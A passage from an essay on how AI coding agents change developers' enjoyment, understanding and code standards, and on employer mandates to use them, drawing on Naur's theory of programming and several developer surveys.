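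One reply is that agents take over tedious work first. Mali and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 2,000 developers in which being stuck on a problem was among the most frequent causes of unhappiness, and repetitive tasks were in the top ten. An agent can help with both. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 26 people mentioned agents as suitable for tedious or repetitive tasks, and nobody called them unsuitable.

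This reply was stronger when AI mostly wrote boilerplate and tests. Agents can now write features too, and many users let them. Developers also differ in what they find tedious. In another study that Mali and colleagues cite, developers found fixing bugs more satisfying than their work in general, and wanted to stay involved even when a tool could do the repair. A manager who gives all small bugs to an agent to spare the team a chore may be taking away work that some of them enjoy.

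Others say the pleasure was always in building. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis, argues in *Don't Fall into the Anti-AI Hype* (2026) that programmers who stayed up late were excited to see their project working, and that AI lets them build more. Some developers who use agents agree. One, in the survey by Ververs and colleagues, gets "the satisfaction of coding too" from working out the goal alone and having the agent type it up.

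Both sides may be describing their own experience accurately. Two programmers can do the same job for years, one because they enjoy the puzzle of getting the code right and the other because they enjoy having a finished program. They had little reason to notice this difference when they had to write code by hand. An agent takes away much of the puzzle and delivers the finished program sooner, which makes the job less enjoyable for the first programmer and more enjoyable for the second.

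Faster agents would help if programmers lose focus because they are waiting, but could make it worse if the cause is that they no longer work through the problem themselves, since they would have even less to do. Existing surveys can't separate these causes, but researchers could test them by slowing an agent down for some participants and speeding it up for others.

### Naur's theory of the program

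The best-known defence of the claim that programming builds understanding is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of the program, held in their heads, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Someone who has this theory can explain why each part of the program is the way it is and how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with. They can also see how best to change the program when new requests come in.

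The web shop's reviewer, who knew that the accounting program relied on the old date format, had part of such a theory. The shop could write that fact down. But Naur thought documentation could never contain the whole theory, partly because no set of rules can capture a programmer's sense that a new problem resembles one the program already solves.

Naur supported this with the case of a compiler that one group of programmers had written and another wanted to extend. The second group had the code, full documentation and advice from the first group, but in several proposals they ignored what the compiler's structure already made possible and added patches that would have spoiled it. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over, so many additions had piled up that the original structure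 was no longer much use.

Naur held that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. A program that agents write with little supervision may never have such a team. It may pass every test, but when the shop changes its refund rules, nobody will know which parts of the code were deliberate.

Naur's account doesn't require anyone to type the code, however. He thought newcomers could acquire the theory by working closely with people who already had it. A developer might likewise build a theory by setting the requirements, rejecting poor designs and questioning the agent about its choices. One respondent quoted by Ververs and colleagues has the agent build a prototype, then asks it questions until the code makes sense. In the Trio experiment, people who retyped the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it, which also gives little reason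 to value typing itself.

Developers seem to want this understanding most where they lack it. Ververs and colleagues asked agent users how they would like to handle two kinds of task. For a familiar task with an easily checked result, 34% preferred to work through it with the agent rather than hand it over. For an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements, in code they would have to maintain, 78% preferred this. These are only intentions, though. Working through a task takes continuous attention, so some of the 78% would presumably hand it over if they had a tight deadline.

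Agents also weaken Naur's argument. He thought reviving a dead program from its code and documents was so hard that a new team should often discard it and solve the problem afresh. Agents have made rebuilding software much easier, at least when it has good tests, so losing the theory may do less harm than it did in 1985. But somebody still needs to know what the rebuilt program is for. If the agent rebuilds the web shop from tests that don't cover the accounting program, it can reintroduce the old mistake.

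Naur reasoned from cases and from the philosophy of knowledge, and did not measure how much theory people gain from different ways of working. His account fits AI users' reports that they lose track of what code should do, and the experiment in which people found fewer planted errors in AI-written programs than in their own. Neither shows that programmers need to write all their code by hand, and a mix of writing, directing and questioning might be enough.

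### Who keeps the standards

Writing code by hand may also keep standards up, because bad code is unpleasant to work with. A programmer who has to copy the shop's access rule for the ninth time gets annoyed and moves the rule into a single function. An agent can produce the ninth copy as easily as the first, so nobody feels the irritation that used to prompt a clean-up.

Reviewing is supposed to catch this, but it can be dull. The respondent who sees software as a craft told Ververs and colleagues that checking an agent's work leads to signing off on whatever the agent reports as working. Mali and colleagues found that 18 of 48 programmers reviewed their colleagues' code less when working with AI, and none reviewed it more.

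Defenders of AI reply that craft has moved to design and judgement. The way developers divide tasks with agents supports this view, since most still decide what a change must achieve and when it is ready. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 67 of the 99 developers mentioned at least one quality they cared about when using agents, most often that the code be correct or readable. The researchers also watched some developers at work, which is stronger evidence than what people say they value. Of the 13 they observed, nine worked on tasks in their own field and used code the agent had written, and all nine read every change carefully. Three others, who were working outside their field, let the agent lead the coding and did not necessarily read the code.

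Judgement therefore seems to depend on expertise, so the worry about how juniors will gain expertise applies to standards too. The 13 also knew they were being watched, which may have made them more careful. Measurements of code quality so far are mixed and do not show that AI has caused a general collapse in standards.

In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher and software developer, argues that employers pay developers to solve practical problems, and that those who love fine handwork can do it in their own time. This is a good answer to someone who wants to polish code that works well and that nobody will need to change, but a poor one where craft serves a practical purpose. Moving the web shop's discount codes into a table, for example, would save work later, whether or not anyone enjoyed doing it.

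### Whether the saved hours repay the loss

How much a saved hour is worth to a developer depends on what work the tool saves and what replaces it. Suppose someone spends 20 hours a week writing software by hand, with 14 on features, which they enjoy, and 6 on tests and documentation, which they don't. The table gives invented figures for doing the same amount of work with an agent.

| Hours per week | Writing features | Tests and documentation | Directing and checking the agent | Saved |
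|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent writes tests and documentation | 14 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent also writes most features | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Giving the agent only the tests and documentation saves four hours and removes no work the developer enjoyed. Giving it most of the features saves ten hours, but it removes ten hours of the most enjoyable work and adds six hours of supervision. If the developer spends the saved time on more work of the same kind, they write features for four hours and supervise the agent for up to 16. The team gets more done, and a developer who enjoys directing an agent would like that week better, but one who enjoys writing code would like it less.

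The available evidence suggests that the new work is often supervision. In April 2025, 82% of the engineers surveyed by Vella and Blincoe said that with AI they spent less time writing code. Among those who took part in both rounds of the survey, the balance had shifted significantly from creating code towards checking it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that agents give developers more to supervise, because developers may need to follow changes across many files, decide when to step in and answer requests for approval. It also cites a study in which some developers who relied on AI felt guilt and self-doubt.

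Developers' choices suggest that many still find the exchange worthwhile. METR struggled to recruit people for its second trial because many would not work without AI, even for pay. This is stronger evidence than a survey because they gave up money to keep the tools, but it doesn't prove that they enjoy the work more. A developer may dislike supervising an agent and still refuse to spend 20 hours on a task it can do in two.

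### When employers require the tools

A developer who chooses to use an agent can stop when the work becomes dull, or do a favourite task by hand. When an employer requires agents, the developer loses that choice, and the employer usually decides how to use the saved time.

Whether developers benefit from the time they save depends partly on how they are paid. Freelancers who charge a fixed price per job keep the hours they save, and those in the first Copilot trial earned more for finishing sooner. A salaried developer who finishes a week's work by Thursday normally gets more work on Friday. The employer gets the extra output, and customers may get lower prices or better software. The developer gains only if the company shares the benefit through higher pay, shorter hours or more interesting work.

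Employers have a reasonable case for setting the rules, because they pay for the work and have always had a say in which tools people use. If one developer spends two weeks on a job that a colleague finishes in two days with an agent, the rest of the team may have to wait. A worker's enjoyment of an old method doesn't by itself oblige a company to keep paying for it.

The case against a mandate is that enjoyment can be part of what a worker gets from a job. Economists call the extra pay people need to accept unpleasant work a *compensating differential*, and people will likewise accept less pay for work they like. Suppose a developer turned down a better-paid management job to keep writing code. If the company then makes the developer supervise agents all day at the same salary, the developer loses part of what made the coding job attractive, though the change may be legal and even necessary.

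Developers can feel pressure to use AI even when no formal rule requires it. One developer told Ververs and colleagues that they wanted to do some work alone, to improve their skills, "without being judged for working slower than with an agent". Lawson likewise writes that mid-career programmers may feel unable to refuse the tools once colleagues who use them produce far more. A team can also create this pressure by setting an output target, without mentioning AI. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, for example, a developer who preferred to work by hand would have struggled to meet the target.

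Some developers probably lose more than others. In Mali and colleagues' data, experienced programmers had the most to lose. Reviewers can have more work because their colleagues write code faster, and juniors may lose the tasks they used to learn from. Some companies may have no productivity gain to share. Ververs and colleagues cite a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which productivity fell at 30% of organisations and at least doubled at 25%.

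A ban would be unfair to others, including the developer on disability who can code again because of agents. An employer could avoid both a ban and a mandate by requiring results and letting developers choose how to achieve them. This would work best where a slower developer doesn't hold up others. A company could also reserve some features for people who want to write them by hand, or let developers keep part of the time they save.

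Hardly any research compares these policies. Huang and colleagues' observations of 13 developers show that people can enjoy tools their employer requires, but the study did not compare them with developers who had a free choice. A company could run that comparison by making agents compulsory for some randomly chosen teams and optional for others. It would need to follow the teams for about a year and record departures as well as output, because the developers who most disliked the new job might leave before the final survey.
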